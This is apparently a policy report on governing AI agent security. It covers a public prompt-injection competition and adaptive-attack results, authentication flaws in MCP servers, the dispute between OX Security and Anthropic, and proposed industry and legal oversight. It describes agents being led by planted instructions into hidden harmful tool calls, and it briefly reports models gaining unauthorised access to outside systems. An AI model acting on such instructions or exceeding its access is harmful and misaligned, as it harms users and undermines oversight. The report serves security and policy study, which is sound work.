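The largest public test since then is a three-week competition with $40,000 in prizes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. The 41 scenarios covered office-style tools, programming, and agents that operate a computer screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final message gave the user no sign of it. Participants succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model. Success rates ran from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini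 2.5 Pro. More capable models were only slightly more resistant.

The participants could see the conversation leading up to the attack and knew which action to aim for, advantages a real attacker would usually lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper limit for attacks confined to a single turn. They did not test attackers who adjust to an agent's responses over a longer exchange. Most of the models also ran with extended reasoning switched off.

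A rate of 0.5% per attempt sounds low, but an attacker can usually try again. Anthropic published figures for repeated attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, using an automated attack tool in programming tasks. As cited in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), they were:

| Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% |
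| 10 | 33.6% |
| 100 | 63.0% |

If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance of success, about 38% of attacks would succeed within 10 attempts and over 99% within 100. The measured figures are lower, which suggests that some targets resist almost every attack while others can be breached quickly. A pass mark would also be hard to write. Under a rule that allowed a 10% attack success rate, this model would pass if testers had one attempt and fail badly if they had ten. The same model's single-attempt rate was about nine times higher in Anthropic's test than in the public competition, because the two used different attackers, tasks and definitions of success.

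By autumn 2026 human testers were running out of successful attacks. Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that attacks carried over from the competition platform succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. They then built a stronger automated attacker that could still reliably make models follow planted instructions, including models that had looked robust in public tests. Every model they tested became much less resistant as the attacker became more capable. This suggests that an unchanged agent could pass a test this year and fail it next year.

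Their test differs from the competition in ways that affect what it shows. It used 100 simulated tasks, and the attacker's goal was a tool call unrelated to the user's request, such as logging someone's health data during a task about tutoring. The goal was often harmless because they were testing whether a model could tell its user's instructions from a stranger's, and a model that couldn't might still refuse an obviously harmful action. They also switched off Google's protections around its Gemini models. The results are therefore a warning about models, but they don't measure how often a complete product would fail.

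Developers say much the same in their own documents. Anthropic told NIST that no model will ever be perfectly robust to hostile inputs, and that any design that depends on perfect behaviour will eventually fail. The Frontier Model Forum calls research on prompt injection "still maturing" and advises against relying on detection alone. Staff of the US and British governments' AI testing institutes, CAISI and the AI Security Institute, helped write the competition paper.

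This counts heavily against a standard that prescribes how a model must resist prompt injection or sets a permanent pass mark. It is a much weaker argument against rules on what an agent may access. Anthropic lists isolation, narrow credentials and audit logs among established practices. It objects to a uniform rule because a programming assistant confined to a test folder needs less protection than an agent that can alter a company's live systems. A standard could allow for that difference by basing its requirements on the agent's access.

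The competition also suggests that rivals can share a test before any of them has a defence to share. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the paper, and the security company Gray Swan ran the event. Gray Swan gave each participating laboratory the attacks on its own models and on openly available ones, and gave the two government institutes everything. The organisers plan to repeat the exercise every quarter with new scenarios, which would help keep the tests current. The laboratories did not need a formal standards body, though they needed an outsider to hold the data.

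### MCP's security record

One company wrote MCP first, and the protocol now connects agents to more than 170,000 tools, according to Bucknall and colleagues. Moving quickly has not always produced a single standard, however. In *AI Agent Communication from Internet Architecture Perspective*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2025) complained that leading companies were duplicating one another's work on agent protocols. Google and OpenAI have since each promoted a protocol for shopping by agents. At the India summit, Brown said he did not know whether the two competed.

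The first version of MCP, released in November 2024, did not require remote tool servers to check who was connecting. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the protocol's origins as a way to reach programs on the user's own computer. In March 2025 the maintainers added authorisation based on OAuth. Zhou and colleagues call OAuth mandatory from that date, while Bucknall and colleagues call authorisation optional, probably because a server could still do without authorisation, but one that used it over the web was expected to use OAuth. A June 2025 revision required servers to check that the credentials they received were meant for them.

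Registration was the weak point. Applications that use OAuth normally register with a service in advance, which is impractical when many different agent applications might connect to any of thousands of servers. MCP therefore recommended dynamic client registration, in which an unknown application sends the server information about itself and immediately receives an identifier. The server then has to check that information, and many people who wrote MCP servers lacked the expertise to do this safely, according to Bucknall and colleagues.

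Zhou and colleagues found 7,973 live remote servers, 40.55% of which offered their tools without authentication. Most of the open servers they examined more closely were tests or demonstrations, but one gave access to over 5,000 customer records that a business had meant to keep internal. They also checked 119 servers that used OAuth, looking for nine types of flaw and confirming each finding by hand. All 119 had at least one flaw, and 96.6% had a flaw in dynamic client registration. Some of the flaws could let an attacker take over a user's account.

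The 96.6% figure applies to 119 servers that used dynamic client registration, not to MCP servers in general. The researchers started with 1,118 servers that advertised the method and removed duplicates and those they could not test. The excluded servers included 316 behind strict corporate access controls, which were probably better protected than the rest. The figure also measures flaws rather than breaches, and the researchers did not access real users' data. Even so, such a common failure is unlikely to be limited to the servers they could test.

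Under the November 2025 change, an application publishes a document describing itself, which servers can look up, and dynamic client registration remains as the fallback. The maintainers moved quickly by the standards of internet protocols, making the change eight months after the original rule and about six months before Zhou and colleagues published their study. But the same speed had helped put thousands of servers online in the meantime, each of which needed the correction, and the fallback lets their operators carry on as before.

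An open body might have made the same mistake. Dynamic client registration is itself an IETF specification. It looked sound, but MCP's designers used it where many inexperienced outside developers would have to implement it. A wider group of reviewers might have spotted that danger, although the IETF's record on early security is no guarantee that they would have.

MCP also leaves much of the security work to its users. Its specification requires users to understand and consent to all access to their data. Bucknall and colleagues describe an unofficial MCP server for the email service Postmark whose author released 15 harmless versions, then added a hidden function that copied users' emails to an outside server. After that change, few users could have known what they were consenting to. Such changes could have been caught in MCP's official registry of servers, but its developers put off scanning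 the code of listed servers until a later version.

### The dispute with OX Security

In April 2026 the security firm OX Security disclosed what it considered a design weakness in MCP, affecting tool servers that run on the same computer as the agent. To start one, the agent's application reads a command from its configuration and passes it to the operating system, and MCP's official development kits do not check that command. Anyone who can influence the configuration may therefore be able to run their own software on the computer.

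OX argues that the problem belongs to the protocol, because every product built with the official kits inherits it. Changing the kits could protect all those products without relying on each developer to notice the danger. One proposed fix was to restrict applications to launching verified servers. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report*, a blog post sharply critical of Anthropic, says that OX confirmed 7,374 vulnerable public servers and estimated that more than 200,000 were exposed. As a security firm, OX has some interest in a high estimate.

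Anthropic argues that the feature is meant to start the program named in the configuration. MCP relies on the configuration being trustworthy, so the developer of the host application, the product in which the agent runs, has to keep untrusted text out of the configuration. When OX contacted Anthropic in January, Anthropic replied that the design was "a secure default". Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic declined to change the protocol and called the behaviour "expected". The developers of LangChain and FastMCP, two toolkits for building agent software, took similar positions. A later update to MCP's security policy specified who was responsible.

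Bucknall and colleagues explain that the proposed fix would also have broken the way every existing local server starts. Each server's author would have had to publish a description for applications to verify, and the makers of those applications would have had to enforce the check.

Anthropic's position is reasonable for a personal computer whose owner is the only one editing the configuration, since an intruder who can change that file has probably got in already. It is less convincing when an application builds the configuration from text supplied by outside sources. Anthropic is then relying on every application developer to add the right check, and the experience with registration suggests that many will not. Anthropic had told NIST in March that tool developers have no shared baseline for what counts as "secure enough". The default behaviour of the official kits is one of the few places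 to set such a baseline for everyone.

A standards body might well have rejected the fix too, because breaking all those servers would have hurt many of its members. But the application developers being asked to take on the responsibility would have had a vote. MCP had belonged to the AAIF since December 2025, yet OX took its complaint to Anthropic, which turned it down.

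## The case for a self-regulator founded by the leading laboratories

A developer that writes its own security rules also decides how strictly to apply them, and its rivals can ignore them. A self-regulator is supposed to fix both problems while keeping the industry in control of the rules. The companies set up and fund a separate organisation and agree to let it check their products and conduct. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning one, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), where "frontier" refers to the most capable AI models.

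A self-regulator founded by the leading laboratories would suit some agent security norms better than others. It would suit incident reporting, because a laboratory has little reason to share its failures unless its rivals share theirs too. It would also suit testing before release. A laboratory that holds an agent back until it passes a test may lose customers to a rival, but those customers have fewer alternatives if the three leading laboratories apply the same test. These laboratories already have the engineers and computers that serious testing requires. They have much less to offer on identity and protocols, because those norms also need the cooperation of banks, websites and toolmakers.

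### From Hassabis's proposal to SAFA

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed that the United States set up a body to examine the most capable AI models before their public release. It would be patterned on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokers. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), he expected industry to provide most of the money, because the body would need top technical staff and a great deal of computing power. On 15 September OpenAI confirmed that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

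*Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*, an article on the technology news site The Information, cites unnamed people who said the three companies were already discussing such a body before 12 September. On that date, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly called on AI companies to coordinate on testing and audits.

OpenAI's confirmation is on the record, but nearly all the detail about SAFA comes from unnamed sources. They supplied the timetable in The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, under which the companies would launch the body without government oversight by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that her own outlet, The Next Web, had not verified the story. The fullest summary is in Chinese, by 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*,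 on the financial news site Wallstreetcn. It gives SAFA four tasks:

- supporting tests by outside parties before a developer releases a model
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- working out how laboratories should carry out the voluntary commitments they have already made
- certifying independent auditors

The working group has not decided whether SAFA should run tests itself. The US government's testing institute, CAISI, already does some of this work, but some members doubt that CAISI has the resources to keep up. SAFA would decide which models are powerful enough to need evaluation. 李 reports that the founders don't expect the first round to include Meta or many developers of open-source models, though SAFA could cover them later if their models became capable enough. The founders have not settled who may join, and Stan adds that they have not set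 out any enforcement powers.

The group has reportedly considered prominent people from both US political parties for the top posts, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Possible scientific advisers include Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Paul Christiano, who advises CAISI and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation. Some of them had not been approached, so the list mainly shows that the founders want political cover and technical credibility. It also shows how hard it will be to find experts with no ties to the companies SAFA would check.

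Neither the companies nor the press appear to have announced a launch by early December 2026.

### How the plan lost its federal oversight

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic first wanted a body with federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, according to the unnamed sources in 李's summary. The effort stalled after the chief executives of Meta and Nvidia, Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang, publicly opposed it. The White House then told the three laboratories to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more.

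Stan says instead that the draft order failed because it did not win enough support inside the Trump administration. The two explanations are compatible, since officials may have listened to Zuckerberg and Huang, but neither shows how much the two men's opposition mattered. Huang commented on the wider debate on 14 September, calling predictions that AI could destroy humanity "irresponsible", according to The Straits Times. Both men also had commercial reasons for caution. Meta competes with the three founders, and Nvidia sells the chips that AI companies use to develop their models, so it could lose sales if a regulator slowed that development.

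### Where FINRA gets its power

FINRA is a private non-profit funded by brokerage firms, and people from the industry sit on its board alongside members of the public. In these respects it resembles the plan for SAFA, but its power over brokers comes from federal law. In 1938 Congress allowed associations of brokers to register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the US securities markets. Since 1983 almost every firm that trades securities with the public has had to join such an association, which in practice now means FINRA.

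FINRA writes rules, inspects firms' records, and can fine, suspend or expel violators. Compulsory membership gives these penalties their force, because an expelled firm must generally stop dealing with the public. The SEC supervises FINRA. It publishes FINRA's proposed rules for comment, and most need its approval before they take effect. A punished firm can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal court. The SEC can also inspect FINRA, change its rules and remove its directors.

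Courts have treated the SEC's supervision as a condition of FINRA's power. In 2024 a federal appeals court temporarily barred FINRA from expelling the firm Alpine Securities before the SEC had reviewed the decision. The court thought Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that the Constitution does not let a private body exercise that power on its own.

On the reported plan, SAFA would have FINRA's funding model without its legal powers. A laboratory that disliked a test result could leave SAFA and keep selling the same agent. A smaller developer that thought a rule unfair would have no public agency to appeal to, and none could strike the rule down. SAFA could make up for some of this by contract. For example, members could agree in advance to pay penalties, or banks could refuse to buy agents that SAFA had not approved, but neither idea is part of the reported plan. Anthropic has separately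 circulated a draft federal bill that, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), would require evaluators to register with the Department of Commerce, so at least one founder thinks the evaluators need some legal backing.

Legal powers do not guarantee good supervision either. FINRA, its predecessor and the SEC all inspected Bernard Madoff's brokerage for years without discovering his fraud. If SAFA only read what laboratories chose to show it, it could miss serious problems in the same way.

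### The White House Accord

Five days after The Information described SAFA, President Trump and executives of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (also known as SpaceXAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. Zuckerberg and Huang both signed, which suggests that they objected more to a new regulator than to outside audits.

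The Accord is voluntary. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers of control. A company should monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour during training and use. An internal team should check that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An independent outside auditor or evaluator should also check the controls. Finally, an independent committee of the company's board should receive both sets of reports and make sure the company acts on them.

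The first layer is directly relevant to agents because it includes controls to stop models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways. By then, Anthropic had disclosed four cases in which its models gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments.

These commitments added little to what the leading laboratories had already promised. *AISN #83*, a newsletter from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, points out that Anthropic and OpenAI had recently said they would embed outside evaluators with "employee-like access". It suggests that the companies' promise to meet regularly to set standards and best practices might matter more. If they do meet, six companies, including three that are not among SAFA's founders, will have a place to negotiate common security norms.

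On 3 December officials met the companies to agree on some dates, which CNA reported from a White House statement:

| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an outside auditor, and announce a process for internal controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and aim for a board committee to hold a first review |

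The auditors are due a month before the minimum standards they could check the companies against. The standards are internal, so each company could write its own, and none of the reported dates is for a common standard. The milestones still improve on the September text, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired its auditor.

The Accord carries no penalties of its own, but the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that broadly supports it, notes that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) might act against companies that break their public promises. The FTC can already punish businesses for deceiving consumers. It could act more easily on a missed deadline than on a dispute about whether a company's controls were "robust", the Accord's word. The Cato Institute also worries that vague terms would give the executive too much room to punish companies it dislikes, since the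 Accord does not say what sanctions the government may use or when.

### Who chooses the auditor

SAFA would certify auditors, and the Accord relies on them. The weak point of both is that the laboratories pay. According to an analysis in Mondaq, the Accord has no rules on auditors' qualifications, independence or methods, and does not require companies to publish the results. A company could hire a friendly auditor, keep the report private and announce that it had passed.

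The Cato Institute considers the free choice of auditor a strength because it avoids the drawbacks of government licensing. But Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with the laboratories to keep getting work. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) quotes him in a report on an expert panel's proposals, including one that California consider having state officials assign auditors to companies.

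SAFA could do something similar without a new law. If it approved a list of auditors and assigned one to each laboratory, no auditor would depend on pleasing a single client. The auditors would still depend on a body that the same laboratories fund, so this would reduce the pressure on them but not remove it. An auditor could least expect SAFA's protection after finding the same dangerous flaw in all three founders' agents, which is when it would need that protection most.

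### The cartel accusation

Aidan Gomez runs Cohere, a Canadian AI company much smaller than SAFA's founders. In a blog post of 13 September, he accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them", who gets to take part and whose interests the rules protect.

His worry is plausible even if the founders mean well. A test that costs several million dollars to run would be a minor expense for Google but could keep a small rival out of the market. The founders would also tend to write tests that fit their own products. For instance, they could require developers to monitor every agent while it runs. That is practical for a company that runs agents on its own computers, but a developer that publishes an open model for others to run could not comply.

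Supporters can answer that SAFA would evaluate only the most capable models, which would exempt most small companies. The reported plan points that way, since even Meta may be left out of the first round. But a developer outside the first round would still have no say in the tests, and could become subject to them as soon as its models improved. The Cato Institute makes the same complaint about the Accord, and adds that a new laboratory that had never signed could ignore it.

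Gomez has an interest in the dispute too, because he sells products that compete with the founders'. Someone who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum suggested to The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create a new organisation mainly to answer public concern, and that it may not solve the problem.

The founders could answer part of Gomez's objection by giving outsiders votes. They could adopt the W3C's rule of one vote per member, though that would be a drastic change for them, or they could reserve seats for smaller developers, banks and other organisations whose systems agents access. This would make the rules fairer and strengthen SAFA's position in court.

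### What rivals may agree on under antitrust law

The main US antitrust law, the Sherman Act of 1890, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, such as those between rivals to fix prices. They usually judge standards under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. A common plug or safety test can help buyers, so courts generally accept that rivals may write one together.

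Courts are less tolerant when a rival takes over the process. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit (the piping around electrical wires) wanted to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical code. They packed the standards association's annual meeting with recruited voters and narrowly won the vote. The manufacturers argued that they were immune from antitrust liability because governments routinely adopted the code as law. The Supreme Court disagreed, stressing that private standard setting deserves lenient treatment when it rests on expert judgement and its procedures keep interested companies from biasing the result.

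The standards body can be liable too. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel* (1982), volunteers with ties to a boiler-parts maker used their positions in the society to have a competitor's safety device declared non-compliant. The society had not approved the scheme and gained nothing from it, but the Supreme Court held it liable because the volunteers had acted with its apparent authority. If an employee of a SAFA founder rigged a test so that Cohere's agent failed, both SAFA and the founder might have to pay damages.

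A good motive is not a sufficient defence under antitrust law. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would produce dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument, because competitors may not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is harmful. A closer parallel to AI is a 1969 case in which the US government accused the leading carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment. The carmakers settled without admitting guilt and promised not to restrain one another's work on the equipment.

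These cases leave SAFA a good deal of room to act. An agreement to test every agent against the same set of planted instructions and publish the results looks like ordinary standard setting, even if testing delays some releases by a few weeks. An agreement not to release a more capable agent before a certain date looks much more like the restraints in the last two cases. A rule that agents must pass a test before release falls in between, and much would depend on whether outsiders helped write the test and whether passing it made agents safer.

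The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gave standards bodies some extra protection under antitrust law. Courts must apply the rule of reason to a qualifying body's standard setting. If the body has notified the Justice Department and the FTC in time, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses from the body instead of the usual triple damages. To qualify, a body must be open, balance the interests involved, follow due process, provide an appeals process and work by consensus. A body run by three companies would have trouble meeting those conditions. The Act also does not reduce the damages that competing companies may owe for their own conduct in the body, so Google, OpenAI and Anthropic would still face triple damages.

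### The subscribers' lawsuit and Amodei's waiver

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI are already defending an antitrust case. On 18 September four people who pay for the companies' chatbots sued them in a federal court in California on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. The plaintiffs claim that the companies unlawfully agreed to slow AI development and so made subscriptions worth less (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

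Most of the alleged coordination happened in public on 12 September, when Amodei published an essay calling for the industry to slow down together and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google expressed support within hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, the plaintiffs trace the plan to July, when leading laboratories signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

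The complaint closely follows the reasoning of the engineers' case. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes the complaint's claim that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". The plaintiffs say they object to a private deal, not to the companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

The subscribers will have to prove that there was an agreement. Four executives who praise the same idea in public have not necessarily agreed to anything, and none of them announced a date or a limit on what the others could build. Mathur-Ashton (2026) reports in *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* that in November a judge refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from what appears to be the same case. That decision settles who must defend the case together but does little to show who will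 win. The suit challenges a slowdown, not common security tests, so a victory for the subscribers would not make SAFA unlawful. But it would make the founders' lawyers more nervous about every meeting, especially one about when to release a model.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and suggested in his essay that the government mediate between the laboratories "or at least enable" their discussions, by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The request makes sense for agents because the most useful security discussions involve facts that rivals normally keep from each other. A laboratory warning others about a dangerous flaw might have to say what its unreleased agent can do and why it has delayed the launch. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the companies did not need to wait for an exemption or new legislation before starting work. He is probably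 right about shared tests and incident reports, but an agreement on the pace of releases carries much more legal risk.

The Accord may be the nearest thing to a waiver so far. The Center for AI Safety suggests that the Accord's promise of regular meetings might serve as a waiver in practice, since the president signed it. That waiver would be fragile because, although the president's signature may make federal agencies reluctant to sue over the meetings, it does not change the Sherman Act, and private plaintiffs such as the four subscribers can still sue. Only Congress can grant a dependable exemption, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has said "there is no world" in which he would give one to companies this powerful.

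FINRA's history suggests another way to get antitrust protection. In 1975 the Supreme Court ruled that stock exchanges could not be sued under antitrust law for fixing brokers' commissions, because Congress had put those commissions under the SEC's supervision. The laboratories' first plan, which included federal oversight, might eventually have earned similar protection if Congress had written it into law. The version they are now reportedly building has no public supervisor, so they could not use that defence.

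## The case that security norms need the force of law

SAFA's founders could agree on a demanding security test and drop it as soon as a rival began winning customers with a less restricted agent. People who favour legislation expect this, because they think competitors keep to a burdensome norm only when a public authority can punish those who don't. Card networks and browser makers have also forced security rules on other firms, so that claim is slightly too strong, but governments have the widest reach.

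After resigning from OpenAI in 2026, David Robinson said that the White House Accord was "no substitute for hard law" and left companies a lot of freedom, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls*. He added that new generations of models now arrive within weeks of each other. Gulf News' *OpenAI safety employee quits, calls for nuclear-level AI safeguards* reports that he spent three and a half years at OpenAI, helped draft its Preparedness Framework (the company's policy on dangerous capabilities) and oversaw the safety reports for 12 model launches.

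Robinson doesn't think a statute would be enough. He wrote in The Atlantic that "we need to look deeper than specific rules or new laws", in an essay quoted by Business Today's *‘Not nearly careful enough’*. He wants AI companies to adopt the layered precautions of nuclear power and aviation. Governments license and inspect both industries, so the comparison fits his remark about hard law. The comparison also implies that legal duties achieve little when the people carrying them out are rushing towards the next launch.

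OpenAI rejects his account of its culture. A spokesman said the company pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down, and it did so more than once in 2026. That counts against the claim that companies never restrain themselves unless a law makes them, though OpenAI decided for itself when it was safe to resume.

In a policy statement, OpenAI wrote that AI-accelerated development of AI "demands more than voluntary commitments" and asked Congress for mandatory national rules on testing, independent assessment, cybersecurity and incident reporting. A company that wants to be careful has good reason to want its rivals bound too. But a market leader may also welcome rules that smaller competitors would struggle to afford to follow, so OpenAI's support doesn't show that the rules would be good.

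### The 2023 promises to the White House

Sarah Myers West, co-director of the non-profit AI Now and a former adviser to the Federal Trade Commission, says self-regulation has consistently "failed to work". She notes that the Accord lacks the specific guidelines on testing and transparency that companies accepted under President Biden.

Between July 2023 and July 2024, 16 companies made eight commitments, which included testing models for dangers, sharing information about risks and protecting models from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the original wording. Two researchers separately scored each company on every indicator, using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on about three quarters of the 480 scores, and the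 whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, ahead of Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies 41%.

Companies tended to do well on promises that required little of them. All 16 described what their models could do, which also helps to advertise the models. All 16 belonged to a forum for exchanging safety information, but only seven could show that they used such a forum to share information about risks. Just two, OpenAI and Anthropic, had arrangements to share non-public information with the government. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. The average score was 17%, and 11 companies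 scored zero.

A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment. The company may still have kept it, because most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe how it guards its weights. Other scores were probably too high. Fourteen companies got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

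The results therefore measure how far outsiders could verify that companies kept their promises. Promises that outsiders can't verify are a serious weakness in a voluntary system, but they aren't evidence of non-compliance. The study also has no comparison group of companies under a legal duty, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence yet on whether voluntary or mandatory approaches work better.

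Wang and colleagues' clearest finding is that some commitments were drafted too vaguely. Companies had promised, for example, to empower their "trust and safety teams", and nobody could say exactly what that required. They recommend that future commitments specify what counts as proof of compliance, fit the companies that sign them, and let the public check compliance, perhaps through a report after six months. A legislature would have to do the same, because a vague law is hard to enforce.

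The scores are almost two years old and predate many of the agents in use today. They are also a limited measure of agent security, because the 2023 commitments covered models rather than the tools and accounts developers have since connected to them.

### What agent developers disclose

More recent evidence comes from *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 widely used agents as they stood on 31 December 2025. It records 45 pieces of information about each agent, eight of them on safety and evaluation. The survey drew on public documents, product demonstrations and developers' replies, not on tests of the agents. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments.

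Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the 240 safety entries. The gaps were largest for the products that companies use to automate their own work:

| Type of agent | Agents | Safety entries with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Enterprise workflow | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat with tools | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Developers disclosed no internal safety test results for 25 of the agents. Staufer and colleagues found no information about outside testing for 23. Only four agents had a safety document about the agent itself rather than the underlying model. A report on the model alone leaves out the agent's tools and credentials, which are what a bank or website most needs to know about.

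Disclosure also varied widely between developers. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight safety entries, while the products of Moonshot AI and Manus each had information in one.

Developers did only slightly better at letting websites recognise their agents. Seven of the 30 agents had published identifiers and network addresses that a website could check. Six used settings that made their traffic look like that of an ordinary person using Chrome. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could confirm where they came from.

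By contrast, 20 of the 30 agents supported MCP. No law required this support, but it made the products more useful by connecting them to more tools. This difference is consistent with the contrast between interoperability standards and security floors, but it is only suggestive because the index records what developers disclose, and a developer may have strong protections it has never described.

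Enterprise products had the largest gaps in their safety entries, but certifications for general security and data protection, such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001, were common across the index. Only five of the 30 agents had no such standard documented. Corporate customers often insist on these certificates before they buy, which suggests that private standards can spread without a law when buyers demand them. But a shop that receives an order from someone else's agent has no such leverage, because it didn't buy the agent.

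Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is not enough and that structured requirements may be needed. Some of their figures are probably out of date, because since their cut-off several laboratories have taken part in a published attack competition and six companies have promised outside audits under the Accord. But most of the 30 agents come from companies that have not signed the Accord, and its signatories need not publish what their auditors find.

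### Anthropic's abandoned pause

Neither study shows a company dropping a norm because of its competitors, but Anthropic did so openly in February 2026. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic had pledged to pause the development of more powerful models if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. The version that took effect on 24 February removed that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

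Anthropic has said that a pause by one careful developer, while others carried on with weaker protections, could make the world less safe. Supporters of legislation make almost the same argument. If a pause by one company mostly sends customers to its rivals, a law that makes them all pause removes the objection. But it does so only within the law's jurisdiction, so an American statute would not resolve the same concern about developers in China.

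The episode is weaker evidence about ordinary security norms. A laboratory that pauses development could lose its place in the market, whereas issuing an agent with short-lived credentials is a far smaller burden. A company that abandons a promise to pause may therefore still keep a promise to use short-lived credentials.

California has already made some promises of this kind enforceable. Its SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and to report certain critical incidents to the state. But a company may rewrite its framework if it publishes the change and the reasons for it, so the law would not have held Anthropic to its pledge. SB 53 is also aimed at catastrophic harm, and the harm from an agent that emailed one tenant's bank letters to a thief would fall far below its thresholds.

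### Laws that rely on private standards

The European Union combines law and private standards most systematically. Its AI Act sets broad duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess people's credit. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, then write the technical details, with industry experts doing much of the drafting. Once the European Commission cites one of their standards in the EU's Official Journal, a company that follows it gains a "presumption of conformity", which means regulators start by assuming that its product meets the legal duties the standard covers. Following such a "harmonised" standard is optional, but a company that doesn't must prove compliance another way, which usually takes more work.

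This arrangement gives a voluntary text much of the force of law without asking legislators to write test procedures. It also ties the law to the committees' timetable. The Commission asked for the AI standards in 2023 and wanted them by 2025, but the committees missed the deadline. Largely for that reason, the EU postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, 2 August 2028.

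The Act's high-risk duties cover the security of only some agents. High-risk systems must withstand outsiders' attempts to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses, which would include prompt injection. An agent that ranks job applicants would have to comply, but the tenant's shopping agent probably would not, even though it holds her bank login.

The Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that, under the EU's guidelines, a "serious cybersecurity breach" means one related to the model or its physical infrastructure. Theft of a model's weights would clearly count, but a developer might not have to report an attack that hijacked one customer's agent without affecting the model.

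California and Illinois have worked on the other part of the problem, which is who checks the companies:

- California's SB 813, as first proposed in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify AI developers. A certified developer would have gained some protection when people sued it for harm. The bill named cybersecurity among the risks to address, so it could have reached agent security, but each private organisation would have worked out the requirements.
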